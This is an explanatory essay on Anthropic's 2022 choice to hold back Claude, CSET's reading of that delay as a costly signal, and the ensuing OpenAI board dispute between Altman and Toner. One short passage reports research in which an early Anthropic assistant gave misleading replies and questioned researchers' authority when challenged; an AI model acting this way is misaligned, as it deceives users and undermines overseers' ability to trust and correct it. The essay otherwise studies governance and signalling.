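# Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022, as unilateral restraint and as a costly signal

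## Claude and ChatGPT, from early 2022 to March 2023

In 2022 the artificial intelligence company Anthropic had a working chatbot, Claude, but did not release it. It later said it had wanted to use the model for safety research and to avoid setting off a race in which each developer releases sooner, or tests less, because it expects its rivals to. Another company, OpenAI, launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023. This was unilateral restraint, because Anthropic passed up an available and profitable step without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. Later in 2023 a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described the delay as a costly signal, an act that shows intent because the sender gives something up by doing it.

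### The technology and the company

Both chatbots run on large language models. To make one, developers train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, on a vast amount of human writing. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) explains that the network learns from this text how likely words are to appear next to one another. Such a model can translate, summarise and write, but it does not reliably do what a person asks. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-3, its 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. One remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. Conversation suits this method because each exchange gives someone a chance to rate the answer.

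Several of Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned with six senior colleagues in late 2020, and they founded Anthropic early the next year, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile. Amodei is the chief executive and his sister Daniela is the president. Accounts of why they left differ somewhat. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) attributes the departure to a wish to build a more trusted model. Amodei told Perrigo about trust and shared values among the co-founders, and declined to comment on whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI. A Wall Street Journal history of the split, republished by To Vima (2026), describes quarrels over power and credit as well as concerns about safety. In that account, Amodei would stay only if he reported directly to OpenAI's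 board, and he refused to work with Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. In his last weeks there, he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which do good by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which research the dangers of AI and address them. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

A 2016 disagreement between Brockman and Amodei bears on what happened in 2022. Brockman held that the makers of such an important technology had to tell the whole American public what was coming. Amodei thought it unwise to broadcast the most bullish expectations and preferred to tell the government first. Brockman later saw that exchange as the core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

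Anthropic was small, with roughly 50 people in the summer of 2022 according to Perrigo. Counts of OpenAI's staff early the next year range from about 300 to about 375. Anthropic's strategy was also awkward to defend, because the company was building the technology it worried about. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay of 8 March 2023, argues that safety research needs frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, because large models differ in kind from small ones and some safety methods work only at scale. The company therefore had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous systems while staying close enough to the frontier for its research to matter, and having a finished chatbot that nobody outside had seen tested both aims.

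### What Anthropic had, and what it had published

By February 2022 Anthropic was running a conversational assistant on a model with 52 billion parameters. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) includes a transcript in which researchers asked the assistant to tell them something offensive. It listed offences by other AI systems and got some of the details wrong. When the researchers asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading replies and questioned their authority.

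The paper is more useful here for explaining why companies release such systems anyway. A model's general performance improves predictably with more data, computing power and size, but particular abilities appear without warning. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. A developer can therefore estimate what a bigger model will cost and roughly what it will earn without knowing everything it will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues call this "de-risking" the investment and count it as the economic motive to build and deploy. They add a scientific motive, since much research needs large models, and a motive of prestige, since an impressive model brings its developer publicity, helps it recruit scarce researchers and can lift sales of unrelated services.

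The paper also lists obstacles to release, including the expense, known faults for which nobody had robust solutions, and the absence of any standards for safe deployment. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, companies in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea produced a burst of models of similar size. The paper concludes that developers will increasingly deploy such models despite these obstacles and the models' potential for harm. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark all signed it. Anthropic's leaders had therefore described the pressure to release models in print some months before they faced it themselves with Claude.

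Anthropic published papers on its assistants throughout 2022. In April it described using RLHF to make an assistant helpful and harmless. In August it published a paper on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers, and in December one on Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers against a written list of principles. Anyone who followed the field could therefore know that year that Anthropic had chatbots in its laboratory. But Anthropic did not announce in these papers that it had one good enough to sell and had decided not to sell it.

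The date of that decision is uncertain. In *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to prioritise safety research over public deployment, but the essay doesn't date the choice. Perrigo writes that the company had just finished the training in the summer when Amodei made the decision, about three months before ChatGPT, which points to late August. The two accounts may refer to different stages of training, since a model can go through one round on raw text and several more on human feedback. Anthropic's statement is the better source for the training date because it is first-hand and was written within a year of the event. Perrigo, who interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees in 2024, is the better source for the decision. Anthropic held Claude back for nine months to a year if the count starts in spring, or between six and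 seven months if it starts in late August.

### The reasons, in the order Anthropic gave them

Anthropic explained its decision in the March 2023 essay. Amodei explained it again to Perrigo in 2024 and, as NDTV reported, discussed it in February 2026 on a podcast hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath.

| When | Where | Reason for holding Claude back |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic, *Core views* | To use the model for safety research; general care about demonstrating frontier capabilities |
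| 2024 | Perrigo, in TIME | Worry about the consequences of release; more internal safety testing; avoiding a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems |
| February 2026 | Amodei on Kamath's podcast, via NDTV | Fear of an "arms race" that would leave too little time to build the systems safely |

None of these statements dates from 2022. The earliest came fourteen weeks after ChatGPT launched and six days before Claude did, when Anthropic had good reason to explain why it was second. The explanation may still be true, but in the autumn of 2022, when the restraint might have influenced a competitor, Anthropic had made no public commitment that a competitor could have seen.

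Anthropic's explanation also changed in emphasis. In March 2023 the essay gave research as the reason, in a paragraph about why Anthropic seldom publishes work on capabilities. By 2024 the race had become more prominent. The essay had already raised that concern, though not in connection with Claude. It warns that rapid progress may trigger competitive races in which companies deploy untrustworthy systems, and it says Anthropic publishes little about capabilities because it does not want to speed them up. The later interviews tied this concern directly to the decision about Claude. A suspicious reader could still say that Anthropic improved its explanation over time, but the essay is evidence against the harsher charge that it invented the concern afterwards.

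Anthropic may also have held Claude back partly because a company of 50 people was not ready to run a public chatbot in August 2022. When Claude came out, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that Anthropic had been investing for several months in the infrastructure to serve its models, according to the excerpt on Slashdot. Anthropic has not given a lack of readiness as a reason for the delay. It is compatible with the reasons the company did give, but it would affect how much Anthropic was giving up in those first months.

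Not everyone agreed that holding a model back was safer. In *Reflections*, Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, argues instead for releasing systems gradually, letting society adapt, and learning from what happens. The February 2022 paper lends this some support, perhaps unintentionally. If a model's abilities stay hidden until somebody types the right input, a small staff testing in private will miss things that a million users would find. But those users would also be the first people exposed to whatever the staff had missed.

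### How OpenAI came to launch ChatGPT

OpenAI also had unreleased models. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from 2026, Brockman recalled that the strongest, GPT-4, finished training in about August 2022, and the company then waited about six months before launching it. If Perrigo's dating of Claude is right, the two companies held back their new models for about the same length of time. But OpenAI spent those months preparing a release it had already planned for early 2023.

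ChatGPT was the lesser project. A team began it in early 2022, and it was nearly abandoned. Kahn reported that testers were unsure what to talk to it about, so OpenAI turned to expert chatbots for particular professions, but found it lacked the right data to train them. Brockman remembered having to pay some 200 people to use the early version. According to a February 2023 Forbes article quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI shelved the general chatbot in autumn 2022 and revived it in November, after the specialised versions had failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had created excitement across the field.

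OpenAI abruptly revived its chatbot plans in mid-November 2022, when an executive told staff to have a chatbot ready for the public in two weeks. Kevin Roose reported this in a New York Times column of 3 February 2023, which Picciano (2023) reprinted in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* The chatbot would run on an improved version of GPT-3, not on GPT-4, and it launched thirteen days after the executive's announcement. People with knowledge of OpenAI's inner workings gave Roose two motives. Some executives worried that rival companies would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out, though Roose did not say which rivals they had in mind. Releasing an older model would also bring in public feedback for improving the new one.

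The journalist Karen Hao, in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, and Reuters, citing four unnamed people in June 2026, both reported that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot led OpenAI to ship its own within two weeks. Hao adds that Anthropic was not planning an imminent release. If they are right, OpenAI hurried to launch before Anthropic, and Claude helped to start the race before Anthropic had released it.

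OpenAI's executives have told it differently when speaking under their own names:

- Brockman told Kahn in January 2023 that the release was almost a Hail Mary, a last throw after the other plans had failed.
- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC in an interview that OODA Loop summarises that the executive team spent an entire meeting, weeks before the launch, on whether to release the tool at all. Computing capacity was short, and OpenAI thought of itself as a supplier to developers and businesses. Altman was for "just trying it".
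- Altman wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had noticed developers enjoying conversations with its model in a test area of its website, and built a demonstration around that.
- Brockman told Stratechery in 2026 that the point was to get the serving infrastructure working under real load before GPT-4 arrived.

None of these explanations involves Anthropic. They don't really conflict with the rumour, since a company can want feedback, a rehearsal for its servers and a head start at once. But they don't explain the hurry. Feedback and a rehearsal were worth having at any time that winter, and neither obviously required the company to take a chatbot it had just shelved and release it within a fortnight. Fear of a rival would explain that. Roose's report also carries weight because he published it within about ten weeks of the launch, long before Anthropic's restraint had become a talking point.

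OpenAI was clearly thinking about getting in first. On 1 October 2022 Altman sent its board an email, later disclosed in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* and reproduced by Willison, about a different product, a language model for people to run on their own computers. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", referring to the company behind Stable Diffusion. He argued that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to find funding. The motive is therefore well attested, but the claim that Anthropic in particular was the rival in November is only probable, because it rests on Hao and on four unnamed people cited by Reuters, who may overlap with Hao's sources.

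### Claude's release

ChatGPT surprised its makers by drawing a million users in five days, and it had more than 30 million within about two months. Google declared an internal "code red" and sped up its own AI products. Microsoft agreed to put up to $10 billion more into OpenAI, and the Chinese company Baidu prepared to release a chatbot in March.

Anthropic, meanwhile, was gradually giving outsiders access to Claude. TechCrunch, in the report that Slashdot excerpted, dated a closed beta test to late 2022, without saying whether it began before or after ChatGPT appeared. If it began before, the test would be one obvious way for rumours to have reached OpenAI. Over the following months, Anthropic tested Claude with business partners, including the note-taking service Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo. It announced Claude publicly on 14 March in *Introducing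 Claude* (2023). The company offered a full model and a faster, cheaper one, Claude Instant, through a chat window and an interface for programmers, but customers had to request access.

Six days earlier, *Core views* had said that Anthropic had begun deploying Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" was now smaller. This reasoning follows from the essay's caution about demonstrations. A model far ahead of the best one available to the public shows rivals what is possible and gives them something to chase, while a model close to that level shows them little they have not seen. Amodei put it more bluntly in 2026, in remarks that NDTV reported. He said that someone else had released a chatbot and the arms race had begun, so Anthropic could now release its own. In both accounts, competitors' progress ended the restraint. Neither mentions a safety test that Claude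 had to pass first, though the launch announcement described the months with partners as careful testing.

By the end of Claude's launch day, OpenAI was ahead. It had presented GPT-4 at the same time, and Claude's debut got a bit lost beside it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI*. GPT-4 could take images as well as text, while Claude handled only text.

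## How the 2023 CSET paper read the delay as a costly signal

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for policymakers by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. They asked how a government or company can credibly show its intentions about AI. They feared that states and firms, which were competing to deploy ever stronger systems, would misread one another and escalate by accident.

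The paper covers three cases. Two are about signalling on military AI and autonomous weapons, and the American government's promotion of "democratic AI", which means building human rights, civil liberties and privacy into the technology. The third, which includes the passage on Claude, is about companies that develop and release large language models. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios (2023) that the authors had looked mainly at governments and had also included a corporate case.

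### Costly signals and their four mechanisms

Careful and careless companies can both announce that they care about safety, so an outsider learns very little from the announcement. A costly signal lets the outsider tell them apart because they value what is at stake differently. The standard reasoning, in Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling*, is that less resolved actors care less about an issue, so only resolved actors will send a costly signal. Scholars call the sender's hidden character its "type".

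In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for a state to send such a signal in a crisis. A state ties its hands when it makes backing down later more damaging to itself, for instance by making a public threat that voters will punish it for dropping. If nobody challenges the state, it loses nothing. A state sinks costs when it spends money up front that it cannot recover. The spending shows how much the state cares, but leaves it as free as before to fight or give way. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which earlier writers had often confused.

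Fearon's mechanisms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two properties allow four combinations, of which scholars had named only two. Quek added installment costs, which fall due in the future whatever happens, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs at the start and can offset by keeping its word. Bomb shelters, for example, are a reducible cost because they are expensive to build but make a war less damaging, so a government that has built them can carry out a threat to fight with less damage to itself. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner adopted all four mechanisms and found examples of each in AI.

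| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example between states | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it backs down | A public threat | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Building a nuclear base abroad | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time | No | Maintaining that base | Tools for tracking the use of AI chips in data centres |
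| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes, the sender earns some back by following through | Bomb shelters for civilians | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

### The GPT-4 system card and the delayed chatbot

The paper's corporate case covers OpenAI, which published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic, which had delayed Claude. The authors thought both companies had gone beyond public statements. A system card is a developer's account of a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. Publishing one gives critics a list of the model's faults and a standard for judging the next release. The paper's table of examples lists the release of such information, including information about dangerous capabilities, under "tying hands."

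Researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks received its system card well. *Decoding Intentions* judged that the card had done less to persuade a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety, and blamed the company's other actions, above all the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as an inconspicuous research preview. It ran on GPT-3.5, which many of OpenAI's customers already used, and the paper presumed that this was why OpenAI had not tested it, or published its tests, in as much detail as it later did for GPT-4.

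But after the launch, competitors tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google created a "green lane" to release products faster. The paper described this as strikingly similar to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. It also listed complaints about copyright, the working conditions of data labelers, and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety controls. It concluded that actions a company never intended as signals can overshadow its deliberate ones.

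"Decoding Intentions" contrasts Anthropic's delay with the release of ChatGPT. It argues that by waiting until another company had released a product of similar ability, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off. The paper classes the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue and could not offset the loss over time. In its reading, Anthropic wanted to promote norms for the whole industry, not to recover the money through a larger market share.

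*Decoding Intentions* compares the two companies unevenly. It weighs OpenAI's GPT-4 system card against everything else the company did in the winter of 2022–23, but it weighs Anthropic's delay by itself. By the time the paper came out in October 2023, Anthropic had been selling Claude for seven months. Applying the same standard to both companies would have meant asking whether Anthropic's own entry into the market had made its signal less clear.

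Later events gave another reason to doubt system cards as signals. A public practice ties a company's hands only if the company would suffer for dropping it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and one governance expert called the card "meager". Both companies drew criticism that they were evidently able to withstand.

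*Decoding Intentions* qualifies its general argument more carefully than its passage on Claude. It warns that signals can be noisy, that some are unintentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, a one-page version for policymakers, adds that the ability to send a clear signal varies with context and technology. Murdick told Axios that "the jury is still out" on how well corporate signalling was working.

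Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out. Neither the executive summary nor the one-page version mentions this, though neither lists any author's other posts. Her board seat matters for how a policymaker should take the paper's unfavourable comparison of OpenAI with a rival, because she knew the company from the inside but also shared responsibility for overseeing it.

### What kind of cost the delay was

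Anthropic's delay does not fit the definition of a costly signal at the start of the paper. *Decoding Intentions* defines it as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down or fails to make good on a promise or threat. In 2022 Anthropic had made no public promise to hold Claude back. If it had changed its mind in September and released the model, it would have faced no penalty and would have started earning money. The delay counts as a costly signal only in Quek's broader sense, which includes costs that the sender bears whatever it does later.

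In that broader sense, lost revenue looks like an installment cost. It accumulates each month the model is held back, and the company cannot later sell subscriptions for the months it missed. But Quek distinguishes between senders who are locked into their installments and senders who can stop paying. A state that has built a foreign base will keep paying for it if dismantling it would cost more. Anthropic could have ended its losses on any day by releasing Claude. Quek thinks a signal that the sender can stop has a commitment problem and may need support from another mechanism, such as tying hands. A public promise to wait for a fixed period, or until Claude had passed a particular test, would have provided that support.

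Lost revenue may fit better as a reducible cost, because a reputation for caution can attract customers and recruits and win the goodwill of regulators. In a similar example Quek gives from politics, a government that raises taxes for defence loses support at first but may regain it if war breaks out and proves it right. Anthropic could likewise gain if people came to worry about AI and remembered that it had waited. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner rejected this reading by pointing to Anthropic's motive. But Quek's scheme classifies a cost by when the sender incurs it and whether the sender's later conduct can offset it, whatever the sender's motive. A company may therefore recover its losses even if it never expected to.

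There is a good defense of the CSET paper's reading. The benefits of a better reputation are slow and uncertain, while a company that arrives late may never recover the customers it missed. Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" in 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, and NDTV reported that Anthropic lost its lead in the market because of it. A lost lead fits the idea of installments better than the lost months do, because it can go on costing the company money after the release, when the company can no longer avoid the loss by reversing its decision.

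The delay was probably a mixture, as Quek thinks many real signals are, because part of the loss was permanent and gains in reputation could offset another part. That mixture may even help the paper's case. In December 2017, Quek ran experiments with 1,707 American adults, who read that Country X had threatened war against Country Z over a piece of territory. Different groups learned that the threat had cost X nothing, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, under one of the four mechanisms. They judged how likely X was to carry it out.

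With sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a cost of 2 made a threat no more believable than no cost at all, and only the cost of 10 made it more believable. With reducible costs, even a cost of 2 was enough. If people judge companies in the same way, a delay could have been convincing even if the company lost only a modest amount and might recover it through a better reputation. Whether they do is very uncertain, since the participants were judging threats between imaginary states and had no other information.

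### Who could have seen it

Anthropic did not explain the delay until March 2023, so hardly anyone outside the company could have recognised it as restraint at the time. Outsiders can't tell whether an unreleased model is being withheld or is just unfinished. The rumours that reportedly reached OpenAI were about the chatbot itself. If those reports are right, the rumours made OpenAI hurry, which is the opposite of what a signal of restraint should do.

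*Decoding Intentions* holds that Anthropic wanted to promote norms for the industry, but Anthropic did not reveal its decision through any channel in 2022, and other companies can't follow an example they don't know about. This is a serious gap in the paper's account. The paper itself advises governments and companies to think about how they reveal a capability and through which channels.

*Decoding Intentions* was written for policymakers in 2023, who had to decide which companies to believe. They could reasonably treat the delay as evidence of Anthropic's character, even though it came to light later. Secrecy even strengthens that evidence in one respect, since a company that tells nobody about its restraint is not seeking applause. But this makes the delay closer to a record that Anthropic disclosed later than to a signal it sent at the time. Anthropic also gave up little by disclosing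 it, and outsiders had to take the company's word that the model had been fit to release and that it had chosen to wait.

A policymaker who relies on an old decision also has to assume that the company hasn't changed since. Patell and Guest (2026) call the possibility of such a change the "type shift" problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which is about how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the usual models of signalling, a sender's character is fixed, but governments replace their officials, and officials change their aims. A signal that would be convincing from an unchanging sender can therefore fail. The same applies to Anthropic, which was then a small start-up about to enter a commercial market.

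Anthropic was much more open when it withheld a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company published a 244-page system card for a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic judged the model too capable of attacking computer systems for a broad release, and gave selected technology partners access so they could prepare their defences. Competitors and governments could read what Anthropic was withholding, and why, while it was still withholding it.

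### Whether a less careful company would have waited too

Observers learn nothing about a sender's type from even a visible and expensive act if every type would have done the same. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that avoiding a race is worth 8 to a careful firm and 1 to a purely commercial one, and that each firm delays its product only if it comes out ahead.

If the delay costs 5, the careful firm gains 3 by waiting, while the commercial firm would lose 4. Only the careful firm waits, so an observer who sees a delay can tell that the firm is careful. If the delay costs 0.5, the careful firm gains 7.5 and the commercial firm gains 0.5, so both wait and an observer learns nothing from the delay about which kind of firm it is. In this example, only the careful firm waits when the cost is between 1 and 8.

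An outsider usually doesn't know how much a delay costs the firm. Suppose the outsider thinks costs of 5 and 0.5 are equally likely. The careful firm would wait at either cost, and the commercial firm only at the lower one, so seeing a delay should raise the outsider's estimate that the firm is careful from one half to two thirds. A policymaker who read about Claude in 2023 was in much the same position, because they had some reason to think better of Anthropic but couldn't tell how much the delay had cost it.

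Reputation can make the signal fail. Suppose any firm that delays gains another 4.5 because people trust it more. A delay that costs 5 is now worth 5.5 to the commercial firm, so it waits too. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem between states. An aggressive state would willingly incur sunk or installment costs to look restrained, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from being left alone until it is strong enough to strike.

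But suppose that the extra 4.5 comes only after years of careful conduct, which the commercial firm would not keep up. The commercial firm then gains only 1 from a delay that loses it 5, so it releases its product at once. The careful firm gains 12.5 from the same delay. A company can therefore recover the losses from a delay through a better reputation and still send a good signal, as long as it has to keep earning that reputation.

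The relevant figure is the loss Anthropic expected when it made the decision in 2022. That is hard to establish, and Amodei described the expense more than three years later. In the summer of 2022 nobody knew how popular a general chatbot would be, and even OpenAI did not foresee ChatGPT's success. If Anthropic also lacked the infrastructure to serve the public then, it was giving up even less. The cost of those first months may have been closer to the 0.5 in the example than to the 5.

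After ChatGPT's launch, Anthropic was clearly giving something up by waiting, but waiting could no longer prevent a race. Anthropic also spent much of the time before Claude's release preparing to sell it, as a purely commercial firm might have done.

On the other hand, Anthropic's founders understood the value of a release better than most, since several of them had co-written the paper with Ganguli on why companies release such models. A young company competing with a much larger one needed publicity and recruits as well as sales, and it could have gained some of these from a demonstration, without opening the model to the public. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have thought it would lose almost nothing by waiting.

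OpenAI is the closest comparison. Its hurried launch of ChatGPT suggests that not every developer with a working chatbot would have waited, but OpenAI was also holding back GPT-4 at the time. In October 2022, an outsider with full access to both labs would have found a strong unreleased model in each, and would have needed to know the companies' plans to tell which was showing restraint.

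## The paper and the conflict between Altman and Toner

When *Decoding Intentions* came out in October 2023, Helen Toner was one of six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a fellow director, objected to how the paper compared OpenAI with Anthropic, and he discussed with another director whether she should leave. On 17 November, she and three other directors fired him. He returned a few days later, and she lost her seat.

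The first accounts of the conflict came mostly from unnamed sources in press reports. Sworn evidence followed about two years later, in a lawsuit over a different matter.

### The board in autumn 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence) benefits all of humanity. It later created a business that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge and could dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI told prospective investors in a 2018 term sheet that the directors' duties "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

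Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. Other directors had left, and the remaining six had disagreed for months about who should replace them, as The New York Times reported in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023).

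Toner described that disagreement under oath in a 2025 deposition, excerpts of which Heath (2026) published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. She said Altman had stalled on adding a specialist in AI safety and had generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups. She also recalled an email from April 2023 in which Altman told the board that D'Angelo should probably leave, because Quora's chatbot service Poe gave him a conflict of interest. She said the directors had already agreed to draw the line at close involvement with a company training its own competing models, and Quora only used other companies' models. She suspected that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. The dispute over her own seat was therefore not the first of its kind that year.

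A single seat mattered because the board was small and evenly split. If a simple majority could appoint or remove a director, and if Altman and Brockman voted together while the outside directors voted as a separate bloc, the outcome depended on Sutskever.

| Sutskever votes with | Toner on the board | Toner gone |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman | 3–3 | 3–2 for Altman |
| The outside directors | 4–2 against Altman | 3–2 against Altman |

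With Sutskever's support, Altman could have turned a deadlock into a majority by removing Toner. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted that November, argued that even a temporary majority would have been enough, because Altman could have used it to appoint a replacement for Toner and then more directors who agreed with him, until he had a lasting majority on the only body that oversaw him. Gwern inferred this plan from the vote count and had no evidence that Altman had one.

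Removing Toner would not have been easy. As long as she could vote to keep her own seat, the three insiders had only half the votes. Altman needed her to resign, or he needed D'Angelo or McCauley to vote against her.

### Altman's complaint and Toner's answer

A few weeks before his dismissal, Altman met Toner to discuss the paper. He then described his objections in an email to colleagues. The New York Times saw the email and reported on it in the week after the dismissal. Altman complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's efforts to keep its technology safe while praising Anthropic's approach. He also thought the timing was dangerous because the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI. Futurism, summarising the Times, linked that investigation to a data breach that exposed users' personal information.

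The email is good evidence of what Altman thought, since he wrote it to colleagues before his dismissal, but weaker evidence of what he and Toner said to each other. It also shows that he took the comparison with Anthropic seriously, which suggests that he thought a rival's reputation for caution had some value.

Toner defended the paper as academic work. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, she told the board that she had been writing for academics, had not expected a wider audience, and wished she had phrased some things better. Some OpenAI executives replied that everything about the company ends up in the press.

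Sutskever testified about the paper on 1 October 2025, when one of OpenAI's lawyers questioned him. He no longer remembered what it had criticised, but he remembered that it had praised Anthropic and that he had thought it a strange thing for Toner to write. When asked whether it was appropriate for a director, he answered that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had talked with at least Altman about asking her to leave the board, and had expressed support for the idea "at least at one point".

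Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he was hardly protecting Altman, since in the same deposition he confirmed writing a memo in 2023 that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". His testimony weakens Gwern's suggestion that the paper was only a pretext. Altman may have seen an advantage in removing Toner, but a director who wanted Altman gone also thought she had done something wrong.

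### What McCauley did or did not say

The more serious accusation concerns Altman's methods. By early December 2023, two publications had described a campaign against Toner, though neither account was sworn. The Information reported that Altman had tried to push her out with the help of other directors, according to The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023). Charles Duhigg of The New Yorker, citing a person familiar with the events, reported that Altman had set directors against one another to force her off, as The Decoder recounted in *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

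Toner, who was not under oath either, made the accusation in her own name in May 2024 on a podcast hosted by Bilawal Sidhu. She said that after the paper came out, Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board. Fortune (2024) reported her as saying that matters came to a head after its publication. She also said that Altman had an innocuous explanation for each earlier incident, but that the four directors who dismissed him eventually concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

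In McCauley's deposition, a lawyer asked her whether one of the incidents behind the dismissal was Altman's "misrepresentation about you allegedly saying Ms. Toner should obviously leave the board", and she said yes. The jury in the later trial heard that Altman had told Sutskever that another director wanted Toner to resign, and that the director denied saying so, according to Field and Lopatto (2026) in The Verge's live blog, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*.

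If Altman did say this, it would have been an effective way to tell Sutskever that an outside director was ready to provide the missing vote, and to put pressure on Toner to resign.

McCauley could testify from her own knowledge that she had never held that opinion, but not about what Altman told Sutskever. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever what he and Altman had said about Toner leaving, he answered that he did not remember the specifics. Altman may also have honestly misunderstood McCauley, if she had criticized the paper in some milder way and he heard more than she meant. The sworn evidence makes the accusation more likely to be true than it looked in 2023, but it still rests largely on what directors learned from one another.

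### The dismissal and the trial

By the time the paper appeared, Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that a series of departures had created that majority. The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey had written that he was waiting for such a moment, and he confirmed her account when a lawyer read it to him.

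Hagey's 2025 book about OpenAI also traces the board's distrust to well before the paper. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey's insider sources were not under oath, but McCauley confirmed in her deposition that this episode was a factor in Altman's dismissal.

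In autumn 2023 Sutskever took his concerns to the outside directors, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved, and he said in 2025 that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

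By Altman's account, the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid with them. Staff threatened to leave, and Sutskever changed sides because he thought OpenAI would not survive otherwise. That weekend the board briefly discussed merging with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner was the director most supportive of the merger, which she publicly disputed, according to the Marketing AI Institute. D'Angelo was the only previous director to stay on the new board that took over when Altman returned.

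The sworn evidence came from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, accused its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had paid for. In May 2026 the jury watched video of Toner's and McCauley's depositions. Toner said the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior", adding "so no one single cause". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that the pattern she described concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke of lies, resistance to oversight and the worries of senior staff, and said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

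Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses, including Toner and McCauley, who had testified that Altman lied to them or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. He also testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and attributed the conflict to misunderstandings, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. These general denials leave the remark about McCauley unresolved.

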